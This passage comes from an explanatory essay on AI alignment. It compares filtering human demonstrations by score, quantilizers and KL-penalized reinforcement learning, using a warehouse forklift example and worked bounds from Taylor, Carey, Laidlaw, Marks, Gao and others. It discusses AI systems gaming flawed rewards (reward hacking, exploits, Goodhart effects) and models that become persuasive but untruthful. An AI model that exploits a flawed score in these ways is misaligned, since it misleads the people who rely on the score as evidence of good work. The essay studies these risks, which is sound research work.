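Management research shows that such selection can mislead. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell points out that the companies anyone can observe are those left after many others were eliminated. Among these survivors, he shows, risky practices can look like causes of success even if they make no difference in the full population. Suppose 100 cautious companies each earn 10 million dollars. Of 100 risky ones, half earn 30 million and half lose 10 million and close. Both groups average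 10 million, but an observer who arrives later sees cautious companies earning 10 million and risky ones earning 30 million. Stanford GSB (2004) reports that when Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures, they said they hadn't, because they were "interested in success".

The same could happen with drivers. If the ones who race around blind corners either finish early or hit something and lose their jobs, the racers left to record will look both quick and safe. The model trained on all 1,000 jobs would learn from this biased sample too, so even the "pure" data would already have been selected by results, with the errors that selection introduces.

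Selection also continues after training. Carey suggests modeling language models as quantilizers whose q is the probability that a human would have written the prompt. A prompt that a person would write once in a billion texts then amounts to about 30 bits of selection. Users choose and revise their prompts according to the results they get, so a strict rule against selection by results would also prohibit this kind of prompting, even for a model trained by pure imitation.

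A defender of the strict view can reply that hiring selects a whole person rather than individual jobs. An employer who hires a quick driver also gets that driver's caution, habits and concern for colleagues. A filter that ranks jobs can keep the one job in a year on which a careful driver skipped the check and drop all the others. This difference suggests that a warehouse that wants faster data should choose among drivers and keep every job done by those it chooses. But hiring has risks too, and a commenter on *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* warns that selecting hard among many people tends to pick out liars who game the criteria.

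### Filtering for harm and filtering for success

Dropping drivers who ram shelves on purpose is also selection, though almost nobody objects to it. Removing 5 jobs in 1,000 is about 0.007 bits of selection, and if all selection is unacceptable, so is this. Defenders of the strict view can reply that the criterion matters. A harm filter checks for something people care about directly, while a speed filter checks for something that usually goes along with what they want. In terms of Carey's sum, checking for sabotage moves part of the hidden value into the score.

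The two filters feel different partly because they differ in how much they select. If the manager overlooks a saboteur, that saboteur's jobs remain about as common as under pure imitation, but if the speed filter favors the wrong jobs, their share can double. However, dropping the slowest 5 jobs in 1,000 would select no more strongly than dropping the 5 saboteurs' jobs, and a harm filter can also select strongly. A manager who drops every job in which a forklift stopped in a traffic lane would remove the jobs of drivers who stopped to clear obstacles, as the speed filter did.

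A harm filter that looks only at outcomes also removes evidence that an action is dangerous. Suppose 2 of the 50 drivers who skipped the check hit someone, and the warehouse drops those two jobs. The share of skipped checks falls slightly, from 5% to 4.8%, so an imitator that only copies actions becomes a little safer. But the remaining recordings show 48 skipped checks and no accidents. Anyone who uses them to find out whether the check matters, including a model that learns to predict what happens next, will get the misleading picture Denrell describes. Dropping all 50 jobs because the driver skipped the check would avoid this, but the manager would have to know beforehand that skipping it is dangerous.

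A defender of the strict view who replies this way gives up the claim that any selection ends the safety argument, and has to judge each score on its merits. That is hard when nobody has noticed the score's errors.

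## What does staying close to human behavior guarantee?

The closeness view would be most useful if it gave some protection against unnoticed errors in the score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proved a guarantee of this kind in a 2016 paper on quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. A perfect imitator of the fastest half of the warehouse's jobs is a quantilizer with q = 0.5. So Taylor's theorems cover any filter that ranks demonstrations by a score and keeps the top ones, if the model imitates those perfectly.

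### From a limit on behavior to a limit on harm

Taylor proposed quantilizers as an alternative to agents that always choose the highest-scoring plan. A quantilizer chooses among the high-scoring plans in proportion to how often people would choose them. Suppose an AI has to reduce cancer rates and could do it by causing more of some other terminal illness. People almost never choose that, so a quantilizer based on people will rarely choose it either, however well it scores. A satisficer, which settles for any plan that scores well enough, has no reason to prefer an ordinary plan to a bizarre one, and MIRI's announcement raises the objection that it might reach its target by building a second agent that maximizes.

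*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares staying close to human behavior to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. If the heap holds 1,000 apples and someone first throws out the less shiny half, the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 1 in 500, even if rot makes apples shinier.

To turn this into a limit on harm, suppose that hidden value is never positive, so that whatever the score leaves out is either bad or neutral. Call the unscored harm in a behavior its hidden loss, and let k be the average hidden loss in the unfiltered demonstrations:

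k = sum over all behaviors of (share × hidden loss).

Keeping the top fraction q multiplies each share by at most 1/q. No term in the sum is negative, so the total also grows by at most 1/q:

expected hidden loss after filtering ≤ k/q.

Suppose each skipped safety check causes a loss of 20 units, and ignore for now the drivers who clear obstacles. With 50 skipped checks in 1,000 jobs, k is 50 × 20 / 1,000 = 1. If all 50 are in the faster half, the average loss there is 50 × 20 / 500 = 2, which is exactly k/q.

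The same reasoning applies to disasters. If drivers start a fire once in a million jobs, a perfect imitator of the faster half of jobs starts one at most twice in a million, even if every job that causes a fire is in that half. If the filter drops only the slowest 1% of jobs, the limit is about 1.01 in a million.

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it provides little safety if the drivers are already dangerous. It also depends on how closeness is measured. *MONA* (2025), a paper on stopping AI systems from gaming their rewards, considers keeping a policy close to a safe initial one and objects that the distance is unrelated to risk. This is a good objection to average distances such as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A filter that keeps the top half has a KL divergence of about 0.69. A model that copied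 the drivers exactly, except that it started fires once in a thousand jobs instead of once in a million, would have a KL divergence of only about 0.006. That is less than a hundredth of the filtered model's, although the model starts 1,000 times as many fires as the drivers. Taylor's limit applies separately to each behavior, so it covers the dangerous ones without anyone having to identify them.

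### Why a hard cut is the best filter

Taylor also proved that quantilizers get the highest score for a given level of risk. If the warehouse lets no behavior become more than twice as common, each of the 1,000 jobs can make up at most 2 in 1,000 of what the model copies. To get the fastest mix, the warehouse gives this full share to the fastest job, then the second fastest, and so on. The shares add up to 100% after 500 jobs, so the best mix is the faster half of the jobs.

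Other methods can't offer a better worst case, because all the hidden loss might come from whichever behavior a method favors most. A model that copies only the fastest job makes that job 1,000 times as common, so its expected hidden loss could be 1,000 times k. A gentler method might show the model each of the fastest 100 jobs three times and every other job once, which makes those 100 jobs 2.5 times as common. Its worst case is 2.5 times k, the same as for a filter that keeps the fastest 40%. The filter's model is faster, though, because it doesn't learn from the slowest 600 jobs at all.

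The guarantee disappears if a method gives any probability to something no demonstrator would ever do. Such a behavior adds nothing to k, so its hidden loss could be any size. Carey points out that this affects methods that add a score for results to a score for resembling people and then always choose the highest-scoring action. When the number of possible actions is enormous, people almost never choose any particular one, so there is almost no limit on how bad the chosen action could be.

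### How far to turn the knob

Taylor's optimality result gives the best filter for each value of q, but not which q to use. If hidden value is never positive, a filter is certain to help only when the gain in score exceeds the largest possible rise in hidden loss, which is k(1/q − 1). With k = 1, keeping only the faster half of the jobs would have to save time worth more than 1 per job, and keeping only the fastest tenth would have to save more than 9. *When to use quantilization* concludes that as long as k is above zero, always picking the top-scoring action is practically never the best choice, because the possible loss grows without limit as q shrinks.

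*Embedded Agency* calls quantilization risky for this reason. As the kept fraction shrinks, performance appears to improve while the risk rises, until a failure that may be sudden. In a small example of this pattern from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a text generator produces three possible answers. The best answer, with a true acceptability of 0.9, appears 49% of the time, and a mediocre one, at 0.6, also appears 49% of the time. The remaining 2% is a trick answer with an acceptability of 0.4, which gets the highest score because the score partly rewards something irrelevant. Filters of different strengths give the following averages.

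| Kept fraction q | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.51 | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.04 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| 0.02 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Keeping the top 51% works very well because it removes all the mediocre answers while the trick answer is still rare. Keeping less than about 6% does more harm than good. The score rises with every tightening of the filter, so a developer who watched only the score would think each one had helped.

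Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a similar result for more general agents. They consider an agent that pursues a fixed score for outcomes, where the true value of any outcome lies between −1 and 1. Under their conditions, fully optimizing the score is safe only if it contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. A sufficiently capable agent therefore does worse than one that behaves almost at random. But if the agent is penalized for moving away from a base distribution, even a score that contains very little information can lead to better results than the base. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

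The law requires only that some behaviors in the base distribution are better than others. It establishes that a suitable score and amount of optimization exist, but not how to find them. The base distribution is also much cruder than the behavior of a group of forklift drivers. It consists of policies that contain no information about the world, such as an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The law therefore supports mild optimization in general more than any particular filter on human demonstrations.

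### When the score leaves out something good

So far hidden value has never been positive, but some warehouse drivers clear obstacles out of other people's way, which shows up on the stopwatch only as lost time. Carey studied Taylor's guarantee in situations like this using a "robust reward problem." The designers have a score, a distribution of human demonstrations, and a set of possibilities for the hidden value, and they want the strategy with the best worst case over that set.

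No strategy can guarantee anything if hidden value is unrestricted, so Carey assumes that the average hidden loss in the demonstrations is at most k. The reasoning is that good teachers should at least demonstrate anything they leave out of their instructions. How much protection this assumption gives depends on how high or low the hidden value of a single action can be.

| Hidden value of an action | Worst average hidden loss after keeping the top q | Best guarantee comes from |
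|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | k/q | A quantilizer |
| Never above c | k/q + (1 − q)c/q | A quantilizer |
| Never below −c, but no upper limit | c | Exact imitation, or always taking the top-scoring action |
| No limit either way | Unlimited | Exact imitation |

The second row follows from splitting the demonstrations into the kept ones and the dropped ones. The overall average of hidden value is q times the average of the kept jobs plus (1 − q) times the average of the dropped jobs. The overall average is at least −k, and the dropped jobs average at most c, so the kept jobs must average at least

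−k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

The extra term is the maximum loss from filtering out good behavior. It shrinks to zero as q approaches 1, so the whole expression approaches −k. If a limit c exists and isn't enormous, a sufficiently light filter is therefore almost as safe as pure imitation.

If clearing an obstacle is worth 10 to the warehouse and a skipped check is still worth −20, then in the unfiltered jobs 100 cleared aisles add 1,000 and 50 skipped checks subtract 1,000, so hidden value averages 0. The table below shows the worst case for speed, in which the 50 jobs with skipped checks are the fastest and the 100 jobs with cleared aisles are the slowest.

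| Kept fraction q | Average hidden value | Lowest value the bound permits | Part of the fall caused by lost care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.99 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 90% |
| 0.9 | −1.11 | −1.11 | 90% |
| 0.5 | −2 | −10 | 50% |
| 0.1 | −10 | −90 | 10% |

The faster half of the jobs averages −2. Half of that fall comes from skipped checks becoming twice as common, and the other half from nobody clearing obstacles any more. A manager who wrongly used the formula k/q would expect no hidden loss at any q, since k is 0 here.

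With a light filter, most of the harm comes from lost care. Dropping the slowest tenth of jobs adds about 0.11 per job in harm from extra skipped checks and 1 per job from lost care. In the first two filtered rows, the result is exactly as bad as the bound permits because every dropped job was one of the best.

This also affects how a hard cut compares with gentler methods. Showing the model the fastest 100 jobs three times and the others once gives an average hidden value of about −1.67, while keeping only the fastest 40% gives −2.5. Both methods have the same worst case, as Taylor's result implies, but the gentler one keeps the drivers who clear obstacles in the data. Warehouse operators who suspect that their slow drivers are doing something useful might reasonably accept a somewhat slower robot in exchange.

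### What if there is no limit?

The last row of Carey's table is the best formal support for the strict no-objective view. Suppose that in the slowest of the 1,000 jobs, the driver noticed a gas leak and got everybody out of the building. Suppose also that this job has a hidden value of 999,000, and that each of the other 999 jobs does hidden harm of 1,000. The average is 0, so the demonstrations look acceptable. Dropping the slowest job moves the average to −1,000. Larger numbers can make the result arbitrarily bad, even though q is 0.999.

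If harms have a limit but benefits don't, every filter has the same worst case, no matter how light it is. Every job the filter keeps could be as bad as possible, with one dropped job good enough to make up for them in the average. This is why the third row doesn't distinguish light filters from heavy ones. Once the warehouse gives up exact imitation, its worst-case hidden loss is the same whether it drops one job or keeps only the fastest, so by this standard it has no reason to prefer the lighter filter.

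Carey argues in *When to use quantilization* that the case without limits is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task. The actions people demonstrate could have complicated consequences, good or bad, very far into the future. Carey takes some comfort in imitation keeping its guarantee, and suggests pursuing projects based on it, such as emulating human brains. However, these projects would probably produce systems that think faster than people, but not better.

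For more limited tasks, Carey thinks Taylor's assumption that hidden value is never positive might be reasonable under three conditions. Doing better than a human demonstrator by some small factor has to be enough, the people in charge have to put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations, and the system must not make hugely beneficial but unnoticed events rarer. The score also has to differ enough between actions for filtering to be worthwhile. Carey wrote in 2019 that it was still unclear whether useful tasks meet these conditions.

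The warehouse example exposes a weakness in the condition about score and demonstrations. Drivers do demonstrate clearing obstacles, so the condition seems to hold, but those demonstrations don't help if the filter removes them. The behavior must still be in the data after filtering, and the warehouse's operators can check that only for behaviors they have thought of.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also casts doubt on the assumption in earlier robustness work that a score differs from the true value by at most some constant. It found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the gap can be arbitrarily large in some situations.

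One good reply to the argument from unlimited hidden value is that it rules out much more than filtering. Carey's theorem applies to any strategy that differs at all from the demonstrations, including a real imitator that copies rare behaviors slightly too seldom. If the gas leak job makes up 0.1% of the data and the trained model reproduces it 0.09% of the time, the guarantee no longer holds. By the same argument, replacing a driver who retires would be just as unacceptable as filtering. The theorem therefore can't explain why an ordinary imitator is safe and a lightly filtered one isn't, since neither matches the demonstrators exactly.

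The example also needs an unlikely coincidence, in which nearly every ordinary job is secretly harmful and the one job that makes up for all of them is the slowest. If hidden value has nothing to do with speed, filtering on speed leaves its average unchanged, even when individual actions have enormous consequences. The distant effects of moving a pallet probably have very little to do with whether the job took four minutes or five. The coincidence is more plausible for open-ended work such as scientific research, where a few exceptional decisions might account for most of the good anyone does and careful people might well be slower.

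A second way to answer the worry is to count only harms. Before filtering, skipped checks do an average of 1 unit of harm to the warehouse per job. After filtering, they do at most 1/q, whatever happens to the good behavior. The average hidden value of the faster half is therefore at least −2, a much tighter bound than Carey's −10, and the argument needs no limit on how good an action can be. However, it works only if the total harm people do is small. According to MIRI's announcement, Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. If people routinely do great harm and great good that roughly cancel out, a filter might keep the harm and remove the good.

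### Between a fixed limit and none

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a more moderate assumption, requiring only that the score correlates with the true value across the behavior of some base policy, such as ordinary human drivers. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a sensible stand-in for short commutes because the two go together in normal driving. They proved a lower limit on how much the true value improves when an agent optimizes the score while staying close to the base policy. The stronger the correlation, the further the agent can move from that policy.

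Their measure of closeness is the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in rare behavior much more heavily than KL divergence does. For a filter that keeps the top fraction q, it equals 1/q − 1. It also gives a simple limit for any quantity at all, hidden value included:

largest possible change in the average = standard deviation × √(1/q − 1).

Keeping the top half can move an average by at most one standard deviation. Dropping the worst tenth can move it by at most a third of a standard deviation, and dropping the worst hundredth by at most about a tenth. In the warehouse, hidden value has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so its average can fall by at most about 5.5 when the fastest half is kept and about 1.8 when the fastest nine tenths are kept. It actually fell by 2 in the first case and 1.11 in the second.

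When speed follows a bell curve, the faster half of the jobs is about 0.8 standard deviations faster than average. By the result about correlation, keeping only that half is certain to improve the true value if speed and true value have a correlation above about 0.6. With a weaker correlation the filter may still help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

This assumption seems the most realistic of them for many ordinary tasks, and under it a light filter does only a little damage at worst. But somebody has to know the standard deviation, and rare events can dominate it. Suppose a fire causes a loss of 1,000,000 and happens once in a million jobs. It adds only 1 to the average loss, but it raises the standard deviation from about 5.5 to about 1,000. A sample of 1,000 jobs would almost certainly contain no fire, so the warehouse would estimate the standard deviation at about 5.5. Taylor's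 bound handles fires much better, because it limits the average loss from them in the faster half to 2 without anybody having to see one.

### Exact distributions and trained models

All of these proofs concern exact probability distributions. Carey notes that their guarantees might not hold in practice, because the filter works on a sample of what people do and the trained model only approximates what the filter keeps.

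Sampling alone does little harm to the guarantee on average, but it makes the risk uneven. The drivers start a fire in one job in a million, so about one in a thousand samples of 1,000 jobs would contain a fire. If the filter kept that job, it would be 1 of the 500 jobs left, and a perfect imitator would start fires at that rate. Averaged over all samples, the risk is still no more than two in a million. But the warehouse trains on only one sample, and if that sample has a fire that the filter keeps, its robots will start fires far more often than average.

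The approximation error is more serious. Suppose a model trained on the faster half starts fires once in 10,000 jobs, when the correct rate for that half is two in a million. This raises its average training penalty by only about 0.00009 for each decision that could cause a fire, whereas even an ideal imitator has a penalty of 0.199 at the blind corner. Training would hardly correct such an error, yet fires would be 100 times as common as they are among the drivers, and the limit of 1/q would no longer hold. Pure imitation has the same problem, though a filter can make it worse by leaving less data to learn from. In Carey's experiments, the filtered imitators did somewhat worse than the unfiltered one on the only task where the theorem's guarantee applied.

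## Is filtering any safer than reinforcement learning toward the same score?

The warehouse can also get a faster robot through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, called rewards, for its own behavior. The warehouse lets the model drive, times each run, and adjusts the model to make whatever it did on the quick runs more likely. Any fault in the stopwatch affects both this method and the filter.

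Many people still think filtering is safer than reinforcement learning. Buck Shlegeris (2022) disagreed in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from people's ratings or from a model that predicts them.) He wrote that many LessWrong commenters thought filtering was safer but had given no compelling argument for it. In December 2022 several of them tried to give one.

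### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

Unconstrained reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize its average reward, which it does by producing its single highest-scoring output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

Imitating filtered data preserves the mix of equally good methods in that data, while reinforcement learning may well lose it. Suppose that in the faster half of the jobs, drivers use the north aisle 60% of the time and the south aisle 40%, and that both aisles are equally quick. A model that imitates those jobs keeps the 60:40 split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* (January 2026) describes how reinforcement learning can lose it. Training reinforces an option more often if the model already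 chooses it more often, so a small lead grows until the model chooses nothing else. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyzes a simplified model of training on problems with checkable answers. In that model, when several correct methods earn the same reward, the one that starts out most common ends up with all the probability. Drivers' initial preference for the north aisle would then be enough to eliminate the south aisle, along with any good habit that drivers have only there.

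The usual penalty for straying from the original model, measured by KL divergence, prevents this:

objective = average of r(x) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where r(x) is the reward for output x, π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and β is the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this objective is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, take the probability that the original model gave each output, multiply it by an exponential of the reward, and rescale.

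The proof is short. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is π = π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps, so the result applies to a complete forklift job as well as to a sentence.

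Suppose skipping the safety check saves one minute, nothing else affects speed, and the reward is the number of minutes saved. The share of skipped checks rises from 5% to about 5.5% with β = 10, to 12.5% with β = 1, and to 74% with β = 0.25. A β of about 1.3 doubles the share to 10%, the highest share that keeping the faster half could produce.

Filtering fits the same formula if every job that passes gets a reward of zero and every job that fails gets a reward of negative infinity. The exponential is then 1 for the kept jobs and 0 for the dropped ones, which gives exactly the filtered distribution. A perfect imitator of the filtered jobs therefore also solves a reinforcement learning problem with a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty. A defender of the strict no-objective view could reasonably cite this as proof that filtering is reinforcement learning under another name. But the pass-or-fail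 reward limits how far the result can move from the original distribution. It gives all the kept jobs the same weight, so no behavior can become more than 1/q times as common. With an ordinary reward, the exponential grows with the size of the reward and has no such limit.

### Does reinforcement learning break a useful correlation?

One commenter, davidad, argued for filtering as follows. Human raters make systematic errors, such as preferring an impressive invented answer to "I don't know". A model that has learned to predict internet text keeps some of the connection between sounding well reasoned and being right. Reinforcement learning breaks that connection by pushing the model to sound well reasoned by any means. Filtering only chooses among texts in which the connection still holds, so the texts that pass are more likely to have the quality the raters wanted.

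The argument is about filtering a model's outputs, but it also applies to filtering recordings. Quick drivers are often quick because they know the building and plan their routes, so filtering for speed also selects for knowledge and planning. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, can become quicker just by accelerating harder.

This is a form of Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes for the measure. Commenters called davidad's form causal, because the learner changes the measure without changing whatever made it a good sign of the goal. Another commenter, Erik Jenner, illustrated it with two correlated quantities. If someone draws 1,000 pairs and keeps the one with the highest first number, the second number will probably be high too. With a correlation of 0.5, the first would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average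 and the second about 1.6. But directly shifting the first number up by the same 3.2 would not raise the second.

Shlegeris replied that the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a reweighting of the original model's distribution of answers, with the well-rated ones made more likely. It doesn't create a new way of getting good ratings, so there is no general reason to expect more causal problems from it than from choosing the best of several answers. Shlegeris added that the two methods aren't identical. Which one does worse at a given score depends on how the score and the true value vary together.

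This made davidad feel only slightly better about RLHF. Developers add the penalty at some fixed strength. A very weak penalty doesn't protect the correlation and a very strong one makes the model ignore the feedback, so davidad expected a trade-off everywhere in between. A pass-or-fail reward would in theory reproduce filtering, but davidad thought the model would collapse onto a few answers before the penalty began to act. Lawrence Chan replied that the solution was a stronger penalty, and that filtering on a flawed score has the same problem if the threshold is high enough.

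### A model with three dials

Sam Marks worked out an example with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas in which reinforcement learning does much worse than filtering. A model contains three submodules. A tries to be both true and persuasive, B tries only to be true, and C tries only to be persuasive. Each produces a random number from a bell curve, and the model mixes them with weights α, β and γ that add up to 1 (this β has nothing to do with the penalty):

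truthfulness = αa + βb,  persuasiveness = αa + γc.

The designers can measure only persuasiveness. Suppose all three weights start at 1/3, each bell curve has a variance of 1, and the averages are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Truthfulness and persuasiveness are then correlated because both depend on A. Answers with a persuasiveness of 2 have an average truthfulness of 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17. About one answer in 60 has a persuasiveness of at least 2.

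Reinforcement learning without a penalty can change the weights. The average persuasiveness is α + 2γ, so relying entirely on C maximizes it. The model then has an average persuasiveness of 2 and a truthfulness of 0.

| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 0.67 |
| Keep the more persuasive half | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| Keep answers at 2 or above | 2.17 | 1.25 |
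| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 2 | 0 |
| Ideal reweighting with a KL penalty | 2 | 1.17 |

The last row illustrates Shlegeris's reply. In this example, any method that only reweights answers by their persuasiveness gains half a unit of truthfulness for each unit of persuasiveness. Ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty does this, so it is as good as a filter that reaches the same average persuasiveness. The collapse to zero happens because the model in the example can adjust only three parameters, so it can't do this reweighting.

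Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback, emphasized a limit on what the model can represent. Its weights have to add up to 1, so relying more on submodule C means relying less on the truthful submodules, and the model can't become more truthful and more persuasive at once. Filtering avoids this problem by producing many samples and picking the best. Christiano thought that, with a KL penalty, only a limit on what the model can represent could make reinforcement learning and filtering give different results. Without the penalty, the result depends on the details of training. He thought the two methods seemed quite similar in practice and didn't know which would be safer. He was also nervous about assuming that abilities compete for a fixed total, since that leads almost directly to the conclusion that fine-tuning must trade truth for persuasion.

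Marks agreed that this assumption was the weakest part, and also noted that filtering never fails in the example, however strict it is, yet researchers do see failures when they pick the best of many outputs. The failures in real training therefore probably have a different cause. Marks concluded only that reinforcement learning strengthens the abilities that cause high scores, while filtering also favors abilities that accompany high scores without causing them.

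The result also depends on which submodule is more persuasive. If A averages 2 and C averages 1, reinforcement learning relies entirely on A and reaches a truthfulness of 2, while equally persuasive answers that pass a filter average only 1.5. In the warehouse, this would be a case where knowing the building saves more time than driving recklessly.

### Strong filters and wrong scores

Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer partly because nobody filters very hard. A strong enough filter can also destroy the correlation between score and value, since the two may be related quite differently at extreme scores than in ordinary cases (the extremal form of Goodhart's law). For example, the simplest answers might look best to raters but tend to be false, and then filtering for the very best-rated answers would select false ones. At that point it may hardly matter that reinforcement learning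 is somewhat worse. Rohin Shah expected filtering to have more of this problem than reinforcement learning, because filtering can reach a high score only by finding more and more extreme examples, whereas reinforcement learning can change how the model works. But davidad thought some answers would be both as well rated and as useful as possible, so extreme scores needn't conflict with usefulness.

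In the toy model, strong filtering quickly becomes impractical. If C averaged 5 and the designers wanted answers with a persuasiveness of 5, only about one sample in 10 billion would pass. Chan noted that reinforcement learning routinely finds sentences that the original model would produce less than once in 10 trillion tries, and that nobody would ever draw that many samples. But Chan didn't think that picking the best of 10 trillion samples would clearly be safe either. Filtering a warehouse's 1,000 recordings can't select nearly that strongly, because the strictest possible filter keeps one job in 1,000.

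Chan's other example favors filtering more clearly. In it, a million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one bad sentence wrongly gets a score of 100,000. A filter that keeps only sentences scoring above 99 passes about 10,000 of them, so the bad one appears about once in 10,000 outputs. Chan thought it would be very tricky, if not impossible, to set a KL penalty that improved the scores without making the model repeat the bad sentence over and over.

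The reweighting formula confirms this. β has to be about 21,700 to hold the bad sentence to one output in 10,000. At that value, the average score of the ordinary sentences rises only from 50 to 50.04, whereas the filter raises it to about 99.5. Lowering β to about 7,200 raises the ordinary average to only 50.1, and the bad sentence then makes up half of the output.

Capping every score at 100 fixes most of this. With β = 0.5, the ordinary sentences then average 99.5, as they do with the filter, and the bad sentence appears about once in 5,000 outputs. So the filter's protection comes from using ranks, which are the same whether the top score is 101 or 100,000. A warehouse using reinforcement learning can get some of the same protection by capping the reward.

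Chan also placed both methods in the same theoretical framework. Taylor's theorem supports the filter's hard cut, while KL-penalized reinforcement learning is the best choice in a similar problem where the true reward is known to be close enough to the score. Designers who trust the score except for a few possible blunders would do better with the filter.

### Three ways to ask for success

Marks's earlier post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* compares ways of selecting for success. It discusses decision transformers, which learn from recordings labeled with their scores, so that a user can later ask for behavior that goes with a high score. In the ideal case, asking such a model for the faster half of jobs is the same as dropping the slower half and imitating the rest. A user can ask for high-scoring behavior in three ways.

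The user can request a fixed score, such as finishing a job in four minutes. Marks compares this to a satisficer. The request is more demanding when fewer drivers finish that fast. If a third of them do, the request is mild, but if only one in 10,000 does, the model has to imitate a single odd recording or guess.

The user can instead name a percentile, such as the top 5% of recorded scores. This implements a quantilizer and is the version Marks was most excited about. The user knows q in advance, so the limit of 1/q applies whatever the scores are.

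The last way is to favor higher scores exponentially. The system draws a score with probability proportional to how common that score is times its exponential, then asks the model for a job with that score. If the model is accurate, this gives the same distribution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Marks was more nervous about this method because an action with a very high reward becomes likely even if people almost never take it. Marks expected it to exploit flaws in a reward about as much as penalized reinforcement learning does, and hoped the percentile version would be less aggressive.

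A commenter on the post argued that percentiles could fail in the same way. The commenter expected that if scores averaged about 100 and the model found an exploit worth 10,000, it would infer that high scores lie near 10,000 and switch to the exploit at once. Marks replied that the target comes from a stored list of past scores, not from the model's beliefs about what is possible. If one of 10,000 stored runs uses the exploit, it is one of 500 runs in the top 5%, and a model that always used the exploit would predict the other 499 very badly. Matching the top 5% would mean using the exploit in 1 of 500 runs, which is 20 times the original rate and the largest increase possible for q = 0.05.

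Marks's reply is right about a single round of accurate training, which is the case that matters for a filter on human recordings. The commenter's objection is stronger against Marks's full proposal, in which the model keeps training on its own runs, because the exploit can become more common with each round.

### Imitating successes can make things worse

Copying successful examples doesn't always make a model succeed more often. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* for a method that labels each recorded action with an outcome that followed it, and then trains a model to predict the action from the outcome.

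The method can be split into two steps. The first mixes the experience from all the tasks, including actions that people took while trying to do something else. The second reweights that mixture toward the actions that led to the desired outcome. The second step always helps, but the first can do more harm than the second repairs. In a simple example with two tasks, the new policies scored about 13% lower than the old ones. Repeating the method can make the results worse each time.

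Suppose the warehouse tells half its drivers to be quick and the other half to be quiet. The quick drivers use the east aisle 90% of the time, and the quiet ones use the west aisle 90% of the time. Jobs finish quickly 60% of the time in the east aisle and 40% in the west, so the quick drivers finish 58% of their jobs quickly. Each aisle appears in half of the combined recordings. If the warehouse keeps only the recordings of quick jobs, 60% of those use the east aisle, and a model that imitates them finishes 52% of its jobs quickly. That is better than the 50% average across all drivers, but worse than the quick drivers' 58%.

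On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, correcting for the mixing step produced a median improvement of only 3%. When Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the data, the median improvement was 149% for skewed actions and 62% for skewed goals. The problem is real, but its size depends on how mixed the recordings are.

With only one desired outcome, the mixing step disappears and the reweighting can only help. If developers repeat the process with exact updates, collecting new runs from the improved model each time, it reaches the policy with the highest possible reward. This convergence is a stronger reason than the KL formula to see filtering as a relative of reinforcement learning, because filtering human recordings once is one step of the same process.

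### What happened when researchers measured both

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n is closely related to filtering. A behavior can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, so it can become at most n times as common. Best-of-two therefore at most doubles a behavior's share, as does keeping the top half of outputs.

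Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true value. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimized language models against those. With both methods the true score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted

best-of-n: true score = d(a − bd)
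reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b log d),

with different constants a and b for each method. They had fitted the first formula to data up to n = 1,000 before they tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than filtering to get the same improvement, but that doesn't necessarily make it riskier. Gao and colleagues warned against comparing methods by KL divergence, because a model can move a long way from its starting point in directions unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by the score they were optimizing. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the measured and true scores, but reached a higher peak true score. Shlegeris mentioned the similarity in the 2022 discussion, but didn't treat it as much evidence about more powerful systems.

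The KL penalty did less than the theory suggests. At a given KL divergence, it raised measured scores but not true scores, and it had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could be very sensitive to training settings.

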